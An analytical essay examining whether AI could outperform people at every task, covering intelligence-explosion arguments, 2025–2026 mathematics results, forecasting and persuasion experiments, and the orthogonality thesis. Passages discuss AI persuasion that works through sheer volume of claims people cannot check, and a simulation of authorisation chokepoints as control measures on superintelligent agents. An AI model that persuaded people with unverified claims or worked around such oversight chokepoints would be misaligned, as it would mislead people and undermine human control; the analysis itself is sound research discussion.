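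Chalmers offers two main reasons to accept the first premise. First, the brain seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce something similar much faster.

The second premise depends on people building the first AI with what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve that method to get geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar problem. Once an emulation behaves just like the person it copies, making it more accurate doesn't make it any cleverer. If emulation were the only way to build AI, we could have human-level machines for a long time without getting AI+. We would need another method, which emulated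 researchers might help find.

Chalmers thinks machine learning is probably extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. He doubts that humans are already as intelligent as anything can be, or that our ability to create intelligence stops at our own level, since it would be a strange coincidence if the limit were exactly where we are.

The premise could fail for a less coincidental reason if a system learns by imitating people. The human level is then special because the examples come from humans, and better algorithms and longer training might only produce a better imitation. Whether machine learning is extendible in the required sense therefore depends on what the system learns from.

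The third premise relies on I. J. Good's idea that more intelligent machines are better at designing machines. Chalmers points out that this requires a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, then after 49 generations the latest system is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains halve each time (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), no system will be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. These figures also assume a meaningful scale of intelligence, which nobody has developed.

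How long each generation takes matters too. At one every six months, 49 generations take more than 24 years, while at one a week they take less than a year. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that researchers have neglected this. Many recent models of AI systems improving AI use an equation of the form

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is the system's capability, t is time and k is a constant. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially. If r is greater than 1, the equation has it reach infinity on a particular date. Ord shows that such runaway growth is harder to get than these models suggest, because it is impossible unless the time per generation shrinks towards zero. If each new system needs at least a month of training, say, growth can be extremely fast but can't run away in this sense. This is a reason to doubt the most explosive scenarios, but it isn't a reason to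 expect progress to stop at the human level.

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that requires only an ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, rather than a single quantity called intelligence. Other abilities improve to the extent that they are linked to that ability. He thinks such a link is more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. This version doesn't support the claim that a digital intelligence would outperform people at every task, because an ability with no such link might not improve at all.

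### The "no human ceiling" assumption

Shah and colleagues base their safety plans on several assumptions about how AI will develop. One is that progress on a task won't stop when AI systems match the best human at it. They support this with three claims.

Their first claim is that AI has already exceeded the best people at several tasks. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess programs kept improving afterwards. By 2024, the best had an Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, of 3643. The highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014. The Elo formula turns the difference of 761 points into an expected score:

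1 / (1 + 10^(−761/400)) ≈ 0.988

The program should therefore score about 98.8% against Carlsen at his peak, counting a draw as half a win. The figure is approximate, because programs get their ratings by playing other programs and people get theirs by playing other people. Shah and colleagues also list Go, shogi, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure.

Shah and colleagues' second claim is that AI systems are becoming more general. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic, and its successors could also write code and interpret images. The most advanced example in the paper is OpenAI's o1, from 2024. It ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions, scored high enough to place among the top 500 American students on a qualifying exam for the mathematics olympiad, and beat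 people with PhDs on a test of graduate-level science. Shah and colleagues accept that general systems were still well below human experts at many tasks.

Third, they say they looked for a principled argument that progress would stop at the level of the best humans and didn't find one. They call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal". They add that many superhuman systems use methods very different from ours, so human limits may not apply to them. They also say that capability has so far risen along with computing power.

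The first two claims are about different systems, because the systems that were clearly superhuman in 2025 were mostly narrow, while general systems mostly hadn't reached that level. The narrow systems could also learn without a person judging whether their answers were good, which isn't possible for every task. A chess program learns from whether it wins, and AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had measured in laboratories. To know whether general systems can also become superhuman, we have to look at how they learn.

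### Imitation and self-play

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, most of it written by people. If the text contains mistakes, a perfect predictor would predict the mistakes too. Similarly, a program that perfectly predicted the moves of a mediocre chess player would play mediocre chess.

A model trained by imitation can still beat the people it imitates, because different people make different mistakes. Suppose several players must each choose between two moves, and each independently picks the better one 60% of the time. A majority vote of three players is right about 65% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98%. A model that has learned from all of them can take such a vote by always choosing the move to which it assigns the highest probability.

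In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model can outperform the people it learns from. They trained models on online chess games between players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500 when they almost always chose the most likely move. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to less variety in its training games.

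So imitation can go beyond individual teachers, but probably not very far. Voting removes only the mistakes that people don't share, so it won't help if every player in the data overlooks the same kind of move. A rating of 1500 is also nearly 1,400 points below Carlsen's.

Systems can go much further if they learn from results. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned from human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, at first with random moves. After three days and about 4.9 million games, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to zero.

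DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games for comparison. That network predicted human experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training, which showed that playing Go well is a different skill from imitating Go players.

AlphaGo Zero improved by looking ahead. Its network suggested promising moves, and a search explored what might follow, usually finding a better move than the network's first guess. DeepMind then trained the network to make the better move straight away, which improved the next search. Genewein and colleagues think something similar could help language models when developers run short of human text. A model could spend a long time on a problem, and developers could train its successor on the best answers. They need some way to tell which answers are best, since there is evidence that models stop improving or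 even get worse if they simply train on their own output.

Language models no longer learn only by imitating people. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, which often reward the model for succeeding at artificial tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as the original training on text, or more. Rewarding success works best when a computer can check the answer, for example by running tests on a program or verifying a proof in a formal language. It is much harder for a task such as advising a friend, where people may disagree about whether the advice was good.

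### The abstraction barrier

A more fundamental objection is that AI systems may be able to use human concepts but not create new ones. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the 2026 DeepMind report, calls this the abstraction barrier. He argues that computation only manipulates symbols, and that only an agent with experiences can connect symbols to the physical world in the first place. People noticed forces and causes and formed concepts of them, and language models learned those concepts from human writing. If he is right, a single AI system might be superhuman only in speed and memory.

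Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose developers trained a modern model on the usual amount of text, but the text contained no science from Newton onward, and so no calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

A model trained only on text from before Newton probably could not arrive at general relativity, but no human of that time could have either. It took more than two centuries to get from Newton's *Principia* to general relativity, and the many people who contributed could make observations and do experiments. A person with only old books would be at the same disadvantage as the model. A fairer test would let the model use telescopes and laboratories, or compare it with what one very good scientist of the 1680s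 could have worked out from reading alone. Nobody can run the original experiment anyway, because far too little text survives from before Newton to train such a model.

The thought experiment does show that reading isn't enough for some discoveries. Genewein and colleagues point out that a system might propose new physical laws very quickly, but it could test them only as fast as physical experiments allow. They also think the barrier, if it exists, might not prevent superintelligence. Millions of copies that each reason like a person, but much faster, could together do far more than any human organisation.

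### The mathematics results of 2025 and 2026

Mathematics is a good test of these ideas because computers can check proofs and people have failed for decades to solve many open problems. The test with the fastest progress was FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved.

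The two scores come from different versions of the test, but the improvement is still very large. The first score was on the original 50 problems, and the second was on a corrected set of 43 that Epoch published in June 2026, after errors turned up in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the same share of the original Tier 4 problems was faulty, the best early system solved fewer than one in ten of the sound ones.

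But even a perfect score on a mathematics test wouldn't show that a system had exceeded the best mathematicians, because somebody has to know the answers to mark it. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the rapid rise in test scores probably reflects mastery of what people already know. Solving problems that nobody has yet solved would be better evidence that a system had exceeded them.

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom now catalogues online. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom explained that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about, which was useful but didn't add to human knowledge. A much stronger claim followed in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly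 one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly every result reportedly came from one agent answering one prompt. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results.

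The major claims had reached very different stages of checking by late November 2026.

| Result | Announced by | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI, 8 September | Has a formal proof, but it doesn't match the published paper |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | OpenAI, 6 October | Human experts have worked through the proof |
| Other October manuscripts | OpenAI, 6 October | Varies; some have formal proofs, others may contain errors |
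| Kakeya conjecture in any dimension | OpenAI, 26 October | Proof is public; no independent confirmation reported |
| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI, 26 October | Proof is public; no independent confirmation reported |
| Existence part of the Yang–Mills problem | OpenAI, 26 October | Proof is not public |
| Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude, 20 November | Independently verified by computer |

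A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step. It is very strong evidence, but people still have to check that the code proves what they think it does. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found different arguments in the Navier–Stokes code and paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. OpenAI has given its 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the October manuscripts' proofs that nobody had formally checked.

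The two results about the Riemann hypothesis have the best support. The points where a certain function equals zero determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all of these points, apart from a well-understood set, have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's October result was the weaker statement that none has a real part above 7/8.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but the model instead found hidden connections between existing ideas. The number theorist Alexander Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". This fits Lerchner's view that AI systems recombine human concepts, but it also shows that recombining them can be enough to succeed where the best human experts had failed. If there is an abstraction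 barrier, it doesn't keep AI systems at the human level in number theory.

The full proof is harder to interpret. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it as 17 million lines of Lean code with no readable paper. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its main library ran the proof through several independent checkers and certified it as correct. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that these checks don't explain the proof. They also cover only the Riemann hypothesis itself, while Alpöge claims a more general result. The certificate does establish OpenAI's weaker statement, which follows from the full hypothesis.

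In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that proving the hypothesis would probably take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. Nobody yet knows which the proof used. If it contains a new concept, we would also have to ask whether the concept came from Claude or from Alpöge, who had guided Claude for months. Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that Claude did much of the hardest work, but this is one collaborator's account.

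If Claude came up with a new mathematical concept without human help, that still wouldn't fully answer Lerchner. His argument is about getting concepts from the physical world, and a mathematician can invent and study a structure without measuring anything. A direct test of his view would be whether a system could discover a useful new concept in raw data, such as readings from a telescope or microscope.

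The mathematics results are good evidence against a general human ceiling, because they come from language models rather than from programs built for one game. They are weaker evidence about other tasks. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A proof checker can't test a seating plan, so a planner finds out whether it works only at the wedding.

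## Are there tasks at which people cannot be beaten?

A good wedding planner might match or outperform a machine because today's systems are bad at planning weddings, in which case a better system could overtake the planner. Or the task might leave so little room for improvement that no person or machine could do much better than a good planner already does. A test score can show that people are ahead or level, but not why. Only a limit in the task would count against the claim that a digital general intelligence could outperform people at everything.

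### Games that end in a draw

Noughts and crosses always ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Most adults can learn to play it perfectly in an afternoon, and after that a superintelligence could at best draw against them. The same goes for any task where people can reach the best possible result, such as counting the chairs in a room.

Choosing moves at random can also protect a player from being beaten. Someone who rolls a die to choose between rock, paper and scissors with equal probability will, in the long run, win as often as they lose against any opponent. Without the die, people fall into patterns, and a program that detects them can win more often than it loses.

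Draws are rarer in harder games. In 1992, the draughts champion Marion Tinsley played Chinook, a program from the University of Alberta, winning four games, losing two and drawing 33. Chinook's developers proved in 2007 that draughts, like noughts and crosses, is a draw if both sides play perfectly. A person could therefore hold any machine to a draw in principle, but hardly anyone has come as close to perfect play as Tinsley. In chess, even the best player ever would expect to score only about 1% against the best program.

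These ties are also only in quality of play, not in speed. A computer can play a million perfect games of noughts and crosses in less time than a person takes to draw the grid.

### Forecasting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people are close to the limit at some much more important tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI can far outperform people at chess but that few real-world cognitive tasks are like chess. In many tasks, they say, much of the error comes from chance in the events themselves, and people already do almost as well as that chance allows. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

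The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, shows what such a limit looks like. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has probability p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when the forecast equals the true probability. The term p(1 − p) comes from chance, and thinking harder about the same evidence can't reduce it.

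Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. A perfect forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.22, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The perfect forecaster would have to answer more than 300 independent questions like this one before their expected lead over the 60% forecaster reached two standard errors, enough to distinguish it from luck.

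But the 70% depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose reading the local news carefully would show that the candidate's chance is 95% in half of such elections and 45% in the other half. The average is still 70%. A forecaster who had read the news would expect to score 0.0475 in the first group and 0.2475 in the second, or about 0.15 overall. The better information lowers the noise term by about 0.06, six times as much as the 60% forecaster could gain by making perfect use of the old evidence.

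A system that read every local newspaper in a country each morning might have this kind of advantage. People are near the limit only if they already have almost all the useful information, or if the rest depends on things nobody can observe yet, such as whether the candidate falls ill a week before the vote.

Information seems to explain only part of why some people forecast better than others. The business blog Commoncog quotes an analysis of the Good Judgment Project, a large research programme on forecasting. As a rule of thumb, the analysis attributed about 25% of the improvement in accuracy to more information, 25% to less bias and 50% to less "noise". Noise is inconsistency in a forecaster's judgement, as when someone says 60% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday with no new evidence. A machine can easily reduce its own noise by answering the same question a hundred times and averaging the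 answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares language models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, on a continuing test called ForecastBench. In October 2025, it reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The best models already outperformed the general public. If the trend stayed linear, models would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range of December 2025 to January 2028.

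Those figures are a year old, and the projection may not come true. Even a tie would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since they predict only that AI won't be able to far outperform trained people. Their prediction would fail if models matched trained people and then kept improving by a meaningful amount. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, treats their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. That is premature for forecasting, based on the 2025 figures, but the evidence about persuasion is much stronger.

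### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it in typed messages with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

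The researchers tried hard to find strong human opponents. They ran a tournament with 1,154 members of the public and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

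| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best of the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI was still 4.1 points ahead. Among the 275 people in the first two studies, the highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9.

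The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and came with almost no delay, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants largely could not tell which claims were false.

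The best debaters, then, were as persuasive per message as the AI, but they tied with it overall only because the experimenters made it type at human speed, which a persuader doesn't normally have to do. People were close to the limit of what a person can type in a quarter of an hour, not to a limit that chance or human stubbornness sets for every persuader.

This doesn't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy. The fourth experiment came closer to testing the prediction, because participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. But someone who gives 20 pence to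 a children's charity may be doing what they want, so the experiment shows little about whether an AI could persuade people to give up their savings.

The effects also mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. People and machines are both bad at changing someone's mind for good in one conversation, and the machine's lead is small. The experiments covered only typed conversations between strangers. A friend, a family doctor or a good speaker in the same room might do better.

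A reader commenting on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, suggests another reason to expect a limit. People notice when someone is trying to thwart their goals, work out what is happening and adapt, so the persuader has to keep adjusting. This is true, but human persuaders face the same difficulty, so it would give them an advantage only if the public became more suspicious of machines in particular. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, earlier research found that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

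### Problems that are hard for everyone

The same reader compares the moving target to the halting problem, the best-known example of a problem no computer can solve. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Genewein and colleagues include this among the limits of any superintelligence, along with the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

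The limits of computation don't give people an advantage over machines, because people can't solve the halting problem either. A shared limit produces a tie only where people have already reached it, as in noughts and crosses, which people can play perfectly. Where people are far below the limit, a machine can be far better than them and still be far below it.

Other problems are solvable in principle but can take impossibly long. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) shows that a formal version of persuasion is NP-complete. In this version, a speaker has to choose which facts to present from a collection so that a listener becomes, say, at least 80% confident of some claim. It is quick to check whether a selection works, but nobody knows a method that always finds a working one quickly, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

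With 40 facts, there are about a trillion possible selections. Each extra fact doubles the number, so a machine that tried them all a million times as fast as its rival could handle only about 20 more facts in the same time. Its speed still gives it an advantage, though a modest one. A persuader also doesn't need a method that works in every case. Genewein and colleagues point out that such limits often concern the worst case, and that approximate solutions can be very good in practice.

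The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that machines have a limit that people don't. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Lucas and Penrose claimed that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true and therefore can't be equivalent to any such system.

The standard reply is that the statement is true only if the system is consistent. Mathematicians can prove "if this system is consistent, then the statement is true", but the system can prove that too. To conclude that the statement is true, they would have to know that the system is consistent, and they have no way to be sure of that for anything as complicated as a mind. Penrose has also proposed that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer can simulate. If he were right, brains might be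 able to do something computers can't, but there is no accepted evidence for such physics.

### The best agent on average

Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence as a weighted average of performance over all computable tasks. No agent has a higher average than Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and initially gives more weight to simpler ones. It updates these weights as evidence comes in and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, although programs can approximate it. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every individual environment.

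Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors that lock behind it. One leads to a reward every day and the other to nothing, and the evidence makes the left-hand door 60% likely to be the good one. The ideal agent chooses the left-hand door. A stubborn person who always chooses the right-hand door will do worse on average, but if the reward is there, that person will outperform the ideal agent forever.

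Legg and Hutter give more weight to environments with short descriptions. If every conceivable task counted equally, intelligent agents would not do better even on average. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, partly with William Macready, show that all methods of prediction or search then do equally well. Suppose someone has seen the digits 0, 0, 0 and has to predict the next one. If every four-digit sequence of zeros and ones is equally likely, 0001 is as likely as 0000, so any rule will be right half the time. Learning from experience works because the real world is much more regular than this.

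One can even design a task that a particular machine is certain to fail. Suppose a program predicts the next digit in a binary sequence, and the next digit is always the opposite of its prediction. The program will be wrong every time, while a person who guesses by tossing a coin will be right about half the time. If the program also tossed a coin, and the digits couldn't depend on the result, it would do about as well as the person but no better.

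So no machine can outperform people at literally every task. But the proof relies on tasks built to defeat a particular program or on worlds where experience is useless, so it gives us no reason to think machines couldn't outperform people at jobs or science.

### Tasks that require a human

Some tasks require a person by definition. A motorcycle can cover 100 metres faster than any sprinter, but it can't win the Olympic final. A recording by a machine might sound exactly like a human pianist and still not be a human performance. Audiences sometimes care that the performer is human, as chess fans do when they watch grandmasters whom a phone could beat.

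Consent is a more serious example. A system might predict with 99.9% accuracy whether a patient will agree to an operation, perhaps better than the patient's family could. The surgeon would still need the patient's consent, however capable the system, because the decision is the patient's to make. AI Impacts' survey excluded such tasks for similar reasons.

Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, accepts that AI may overtake people on almost every measure, but argues that people will always be better at developing ethical systems. He argues that only beings with a biological nervous system can feel pain, fear and love, and that without these feelings no system can fully understand what its actions do to others.

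Stewart's claim that nobody could build or simulate such a nervous system is more an assumption than a conclusion, and whether a digital system could have feelings is an open question. If it couldn't, the effect on its abilities would depend on the task. A machine without feelings could not, by definition, feel sorry for a grieving friend, but it might do very well at writing something that comforts the friend. Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic than the professional canvassers.

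Stewart anticipates this and replies that a psychopath can also imitate empathy. This is a reason to worry about what such a system would do with its abilities, but it doesn't show that people would be better at the task.

### Weaknesses that may not last

The clearest human advantages today are different, because nothing about the tasks themselves seems to prevent a digital system from matching people. Continual learning, or lasting improvement from experience after training, may matter most to employers. Genewein and colleagues list it among the clear practical limitations of current models, along with handling very long inputs and planning robustly.

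A test on a single day can hide this weakness. Suppose a system gets 70% of a job's tasks right every week. A new employee gets 40% right in the first week and improves by five percentage points a week until reaching 95%. The employee overtakes the system in week 8 and has done more tasks correctly in total by the end of week 14. In a first-week test, the system would have scored 30 percentage points higher.

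For this reason, Genewein and colleagues recommend comparing AIXI, which never stops learning, with the method that trains a language model rather than with the finished model, and measuring performance over a whole lifetime. By that standard, a model whose weights no longer change is at a serious disadvantage. Developers can still change the weights whenever they like, but training on new material can damage what the model already knows, and a single day at work provides very few examples. These are engineering problems, and nobody has shown that they are unsolvable.

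Physical work is harder to judge. It lies outside the usual definition of AGI, but a survey question about "every task" includes plumbing and nursing. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it is easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than to make them match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. There is also no internet-sized collection of data on physical skills, such as how much force a hand applies to a wet plate. A robot has to practise in real time on physical objects, where its mistakes break things, or in a simulation that may get the details wrong.

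Robots have still improved in stages, much as board game programs did. In 2024, a table tennis robot from Google DeepMind won 13 of its 29 matches against people. It beat every beginner, won just over half its matches against intermediate players and lost to every advanced one. That result is two years old, so it is weak evidence of what the best robots can do now. It also comes from one well-defined sport, whereas a plumber works in a different kitchen every day. But it doesn't suggest any level at which robots would have to stop improving.

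People's advantage in unfamiliar environments shrank fast in 2026. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score takes into account how many actions the player needs compared with people. People can solve all of the games. When the test appeared in March, the highest score among leading models was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

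The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also gives a score of 99.9% from the same day. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. The lower score is from a standard harness that treats every company's models alike, so that score is the right one for comparing models. The higher score is from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context window.

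The 99.9% score is the better measure of whether a machine can do these tasks, because a model with good software for managing its memory is still an AI system, just as a person with a notebook is still a person. But someone had to provide that software, and the 62.7% score suggests that the model is less reliable without it. Neither score shows that the system has outperformed people in general, because people can solve the test completely, which leaves little room to do better. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

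AI has been less successful at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

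This is consistent with the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced later in the year, because a mathematician who gives a system an open conjecture has already decided what is worth proving, and a proof checker can verify the proof. In open-ended research, the agent also has to judge which experiments matter and whether the results support an interesting conclusion. The study used only two papers, the people who judged the results had their own ideas about how to answer the questions, and both models have since had successors. It is good evidence that the models had a weakness in mid-2026, but not that the weakness is permanent.

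### When waiting takes up most of the time

A machine's lead can also shrink when most of a task is waiting. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) uses a simulation from November 2026 to study how much waiting reduces the value of intelligence.

The simulated agents search for useful discoveries among 100 real possibilities, some of which they can test only after making earlier discoveries. In the main scenarios, they start with 10% of the knowledge and face nine worthless ideas for each real possibility. An agent's intelligence is a number β, the probability that it picks the best available idea rather than choosing at random. If a fraction r of the ideas are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is

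β + (1 − β)r

Luuk compares a "regular" agent with a β of 0.1 and a "superintelligent" one with a β of 0.9. If half of the ideas are productive, their chances of picking a productive one are 0.55 and 0.95, so the stronger agent is only 1.7 times as fast. If one idea in a hundred is productive, the chances are 0.109 and 0.901, and the stronger agent is more than eight times as fast, so intelligence helps most when productive ideas are rare.

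Luuk then adds chokepoints, ten important steps that require authorisation. In the digital scenario, each chokepoint takes 20 times as long as an ordinary test. In the physical scenario, where every test already takes 100 times as long, a chokepoint takes five times as long as an ordinary test.

| Scenario | Regular agent's time | Superintelligent agent's time | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no chokepoints | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
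| Digital, with chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no chokepoints | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

Luuk concludes that chokepoints slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. This is true in relative terms, but in the digital scenario chokepoints add less time for the superintelligent agent (41 units) than for the regular one (56 units). The superintelligent agent's relative advantage shrinks because it spends so little time on other work, much as Amdahl's formula would predict. It still finishes in about a third of the regular agent's time.

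Several of the assumptions also limit the advantage of greater intelligence. Since β can't be more than 1, no agent can be much more than ten times as fast as the regular one. All the agents reach about the same final level, so a more intelligent agent gets there sooner but never discovers anything the others would miss, and it doesn't look for a way around the chokepoints. Luuk recognises that intelligence also includes abstraction and planning, but argues that they would add little, because an agent that always picks the best idea is only 2% to 12% faster than the superintelligent one. But that comparison assumes that intelligence means picking from a given list.

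The most important assumption is that a test always takes the same time, however intelligent the agent is. Luuk calls this the model's strongest commitment and replies that a faster method of testing would itself need testing. But researchers have to validate a new instrument only once, and every later experiment can then be quicker. Ord treats the time per round of improvement as variable.

The simulation shows that enforced delays can narrow the gap between a stronger and a weaker agent if neither can shorten or avoid them, but it can't show how often that condition holds. Even when a task is almost entirely waiting, such as ageing a whisky for twelve years, delays can at most bring people close to a tie, not put them ahead.

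### What is left of "every"

Taken literally, the claim that a digital general intelligence could outperform people at every task will always be false. No person or machine can beat perfect play at noughts and crosses, give another person's consent, or win a game whose rules guarantee defeat.

The claim that a machine could outperform people at every task they care about is more defensible, but it has to exclude tasks that require a human by definition and allow ties where people already perform as well as possible. Current systems don't meet this revised standard, because they still do worse than people at learning a job and at open-ended research. But none of the supposed limits shows that future systems couldn't meet it. The weakest reading, that a machine would have a higher average across many tasks, is much easier to satisfy.

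## Does greater intelligence bring goals that people can live with?

The argument's fourth premise is that greater intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Many people expect instead that a truly intelligent machine would see that harming anyone is wrong, and would act accordingly. If they are right, a large capability gap is much less dangerous, because the systems most able to do harm would also have the best goals.

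### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named this premise the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and the thesis treats intelligence and goals like the two axes of a graph, where an agent's position on the first puts almost no limit on its position on the second. A very intelligent machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on an island, calculating digits of pi or making paperclips.

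Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at predicting, planning and working out how to reach a goal. Much of the thesis follows from this definition. For example, better maps help a route planner find faster routes, but they don't affect whether the destination is a hospital or a casino.

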